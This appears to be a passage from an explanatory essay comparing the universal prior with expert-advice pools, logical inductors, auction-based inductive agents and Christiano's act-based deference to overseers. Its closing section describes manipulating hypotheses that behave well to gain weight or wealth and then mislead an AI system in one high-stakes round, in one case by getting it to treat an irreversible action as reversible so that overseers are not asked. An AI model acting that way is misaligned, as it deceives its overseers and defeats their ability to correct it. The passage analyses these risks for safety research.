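A logical inductor can also forecast ordinary data. Take an endless list of yes-or-no statements about which the axioms imply nothing, and let each stand for one bit of the data. Let P∞(x) be the price that the inductor eventually settles on for the claim that the data begin with x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant C such that, for every x,

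P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x).

This is the dominance property again, but here the universal prior M is the one being dominated. If C were 1/1,024, the total log loss of the inductor's final beliefs, P∞, would never exceed M's by more than 10 bits. M provably does not dominate P∞. For example, a machine fed random bits has zero probability of printing a complete and consistent set of answers to every question of arithmetic, so M gives these sets a total probability of zero, while P∞ gives them a positive probability.

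The theorem is about the prices that the inductor approaches in the limit. These are not computable, although each day's prices are, so the theorem does not show that a computable method can do everything the universal prior does. No program can even calculate how long to wait until the price of a provable statement is close to one dollar, because we could then use it to decide which statements are provable, and no program can do that.

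The condition also allows any finite number of bad days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore offers no protection to a user who has to make her most important decision that day. The universal prior's error bound, in contrast, applies from the first symbol.

They say their algorithm is impractical and doesn't make decisions. It cannot focus its computation on the question a user needs answered. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

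A user might try to maximise expected utility with an inductor's probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this fails because she would need to know what would follow from actions she won't take. Once the inductor gives an action a probability near zero, its probabilities for what would follow from that action may be unreasonable. She could fix this by sometimes acting at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require it.

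### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using only the rewards an agent actually receives. In each round, the agent chooses from a set of options and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option and specifies the reward she will get from it, called its promise. The agent also estimates her own reward.

A decision-maker is called a boundedly rational inductive agent if she meets two conditions. First, in the long run, her estimates must not be higher on average than her rewards. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises a higher reward than she estimates, she must test it infinitely often by doing what it recommends. She may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

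An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if its wealth is less than that reward. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so one with a bad record can eventually bid again.

Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.6 or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Bayesian theory offers no method except calculating the digit, which may take far too long. One hypothesis recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. Another recommends the bet and promises 0.9, but the bet pays 0.5 on average. If the second hypothesis starts with a wealth of 2, its wealth falls on average to 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and then 0.5 as it repeatedly outbids the first. After about four rounds it can no longer do so,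 and the agent takes the sure 0.6 until allowances rebuild the second hypothesis's wealth.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees a minimum reward, and a fast enough program can identify the option and the amount, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that high. Her average will also be at least as high as the average payoff of an option whose results she lacks the computing power to predict. Their theory also covers decisions that refer to the agent herself. Suppose the first option pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if she takes the first and 0 if she takes the second. An agent who knew her own choice in advance would always want to switch. The inductive agent learns to take the 1/2, because every test of the second option pays nothing.

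Putnam's argument still applies, so the agent needs slightly more computing power than her hypotheses have. Otherwise, one of them could calculate each of her choices, output a different one as its recommendation and predict a reward of 1 for it, so she would never test that hypothesis.

The tests protect the agent from one of the universal prior's worst failures. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI stayed idle because of a threat it never tested. In the auction, a hypothesis that predicts disaster for acting can promise only what the agent would get by staying idle. Another hypothesis that promises more for acting will sometimes win, and she will then find out whether the threat was real, which means that she will also test threats that are real.

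The agent also cares only about the current round. For example, an orchard might yield 0.5 a year if she tends it, or 0.9 once if she cuts it down for timber. A hypothesis that recommends cutting it down and predicts 0.9 will win the auction, and its prediction will be correct, but she will then have no orchard. Her choice doesn't violate any of the guarantees, because they all concern averages over an endless series of the rounds that actually occur.

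### Deferring to people who can correct mistakes

Christiano has suggested that an AI system could start with a bad prior and still turn out well. In his design, which he calls act-based, the system does what its overseers would want it to do at the time, instead of pursuing a fixed long-term goal.

His reason is that many priors and decision rules would lead an agent to keep them if the agent used them to judge whether to change. Yudkowsky imagines a system that has the right prior in the long run because its designers gave it the right one at the start, while Christiano imagines one that acquires it by deferring to people, who can correct it. With Christiano's approach, the designers don't have to settle the problems of induction before they build anything. He considers this a central advantage and thinks nobody has given a strong reply.

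The best reply he knows is that a bad prior could do serious damage before anyone corrects it. People have already been surprised by the simulation argument, the idea of blackmail from distant superintelligences and Pascal's mugging, and there may be more surprises. Suppose a system makes 20 mistakes before its overseers correct its prior. If each mistake causes a loss of 1, the total loss is 20. If each also has a one in 1,000 chance of being irreversible, with a loss of 1,000,000, the expected loss from irreversible mistakes is 20,000.

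Christiano grants that the objection has some merit, but answers that people could make such mistakes about as easily as an act-based system could. He therefore considers these problems separate from AI development and less urgent than keeping control of AI. He thinks they would matter much more if decisions about AI were long-term commitments.

Christiano's answer is convincing as long as the system's mistakes resemble those of the people it works for. It is less convincing if many systems share one prior, because they could all make the same mistake at once, as he has warned. People who reason in different ways are more likely to notice one another's errors.

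Deference also depends on the prior it is supposed to correct, because the system has to work out who its overseers are and what they want. Mu's simulated "mumans" were an attack on this step. Christiano mostly agrees with Yudkowsky that a good predictor of intelligent people has to contain some goal-directed reasoning. If the designers don't build such reasoning in, a search for accurate predictors may produce it in a form they don't understand.

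### Whether the substitutes contain a universal prior

A defender of the universal prior can reply that all these methods reintroduce it. Somebody has to choose the experts, order the traders or decide whose advice counts, and these choices reflect a view about which hypotheses are plausible.

For expert advice, the connection to a prior is exact. Sterkenburg shows that a Bayesian mixture is the same as a pool of predictors whose weights change with their success. The exponential-weights rule for updating weights is Bayes's rule when each expert's loss is its log loss in natural logarithms and the learning rate η is 1.

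A prior over 16 predictors isn't universal. It gives weight only to the predictors on the user's list, so simulators get none unless she included them. Hutter's comparison of priors shows that if a c-bit program can carry out her method, the universal prior's total log loss would be at most about c bits higher than hers. This result supports using the universal prior, but it doesn't show that she used it.

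An infinite list of hypotheses needs unequal weights. In the auction, the allowances in each round must have a finite total, so hypotheses far down the list must get very little. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving the i-th hypothesis an allowance of 1/(n i²) in round n. The second hypothesis takes 31 rounds to collect a total of 1, which is enough for the highest possible bid. The tenth takes about 10^43 rounds. If the allowance were 1/(i²√n), the tenth would need only about 2,600 rounds, but the limit on how far the agent's estimates could exceed her rewards over the first 10,000 rounds would rise from about 0.002 to 0.033 a round.

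The decision-maker's early behaviour depends heavily on the order of the list, just as it would depend on her choice of machine if she used the universal prior. The order doesn't have to follow program length, because any order that a computer can generate gives the same long-run guarantees.

Logical induction gives the defender more support. The final probability of any statement that the axioms don't refute is at least a constant times 2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest input that makes a universal machine print the statement. This holds for every logical inductor, however its designer ordered the traders. The requirement that no trader can exploit the inductor therefore implies a minimum probability that depends on simplicity, much like the universal prior's. But this minimum applies only to the final probabilities, and the constant can be extremely small.

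The reply is also fairly strong against small worlds. The scientist noticed that her 20 symbols alternated because alternation is a simple pattern. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, every sequence of 20 symbols has the same probability, about one in a million, and most of them would not have made her doubt her model. She seems to have been inclined to take simple alternatives more seriously before she wrote any down.

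This weakly supports one of the three claims people make when they call the prior essential, that competent reasoners already approximate it. A preference for patterns that people find simple is much vaguer than a weight of 2^(−K) for every program. Computable approximations to the universal prior also need not converge, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues, so two people could both approximate it and still disagree forever.

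When a decision-maker defers to overseers, the reply only moves the question to them. They must have some way of judging hypotheses, but nobody has shown that it has to resemble the universal prior.

### Hypotheses that behave well until the stakes are high

Unlike a user of the universal prior, a decision-maker in a small world can keep Christiano's simulators out by choosing her hypotheses carefully, since a manipulating program affects her only if she puts it on her list. A short list is also easier to inspect. But a model can fail at the worst moment even if nobody planned it. For example, a flight control model may be accurate on 10,000 calm days and badly wrong in the first severe storm.

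An expert can gain influence by being useful. In the example with 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, an expert whose total loss is 100 lower than another's ends up with about 110 times the weight. If all the rounds matter equally, one betrayal adds at most 1 to the user's loss. The danger is greater when one round matters far more than the rest.

Suppose the last decision matters 1,000 times as much as any other. The algorithm requires costs between 0 and 1, so each earlier decision can have a cost of at most 0.001. Over 9,999 rounds, the total costs of two experts can differ by no more than 10, so their weights can differ by a factor of at most about 1.6. A single manipulating expert then has at most about a 10 per cent chance of deciding the last round. But the best honest expert can't have a higher chance, because the user has learned almost nothing from the earlier rounds. A larger η would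 let her learn faster, but a manipulator with a good record would also gain influence faster.

In a logical inductor, traders with hidden aims can make money by correcting other traders' mistakes, then spend it all on one day to move one price. Honest traders can bet against them if they recognise the error and have enough money. Traders must run in polynomial time, but this doesn't exclude traders that simulate a world before their first trade, because the polynomial can include a constant as large as 2^100. The logical induction criterion doesn't rule out the manipulation either, because it allows any finite number of bad days.

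A manipulating hypothesis needs even less in the auction, where it can keep modest promises until its allowance adds up to 1 and then promise a reward of 1 in the important round. It can lose no more than its bid, however much harm the agent does. As with the orchard, a harmful action may even produce the promised reward at once, in which case the hypothesis loses nothing and the agent has no reason to distrust it next time.

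An act-based system that corrects its prior only after its overseers see a mistake is vulnerable to a hypothesis that predicts their wishes correctly for years and then misleads the system. Until then, the overseers would have nothing to correct. The system could instead ask them before every irreversible action. The hypothesis would then have to mislead the overseers too, unless it led the system to wrongly classify the action as reversible.
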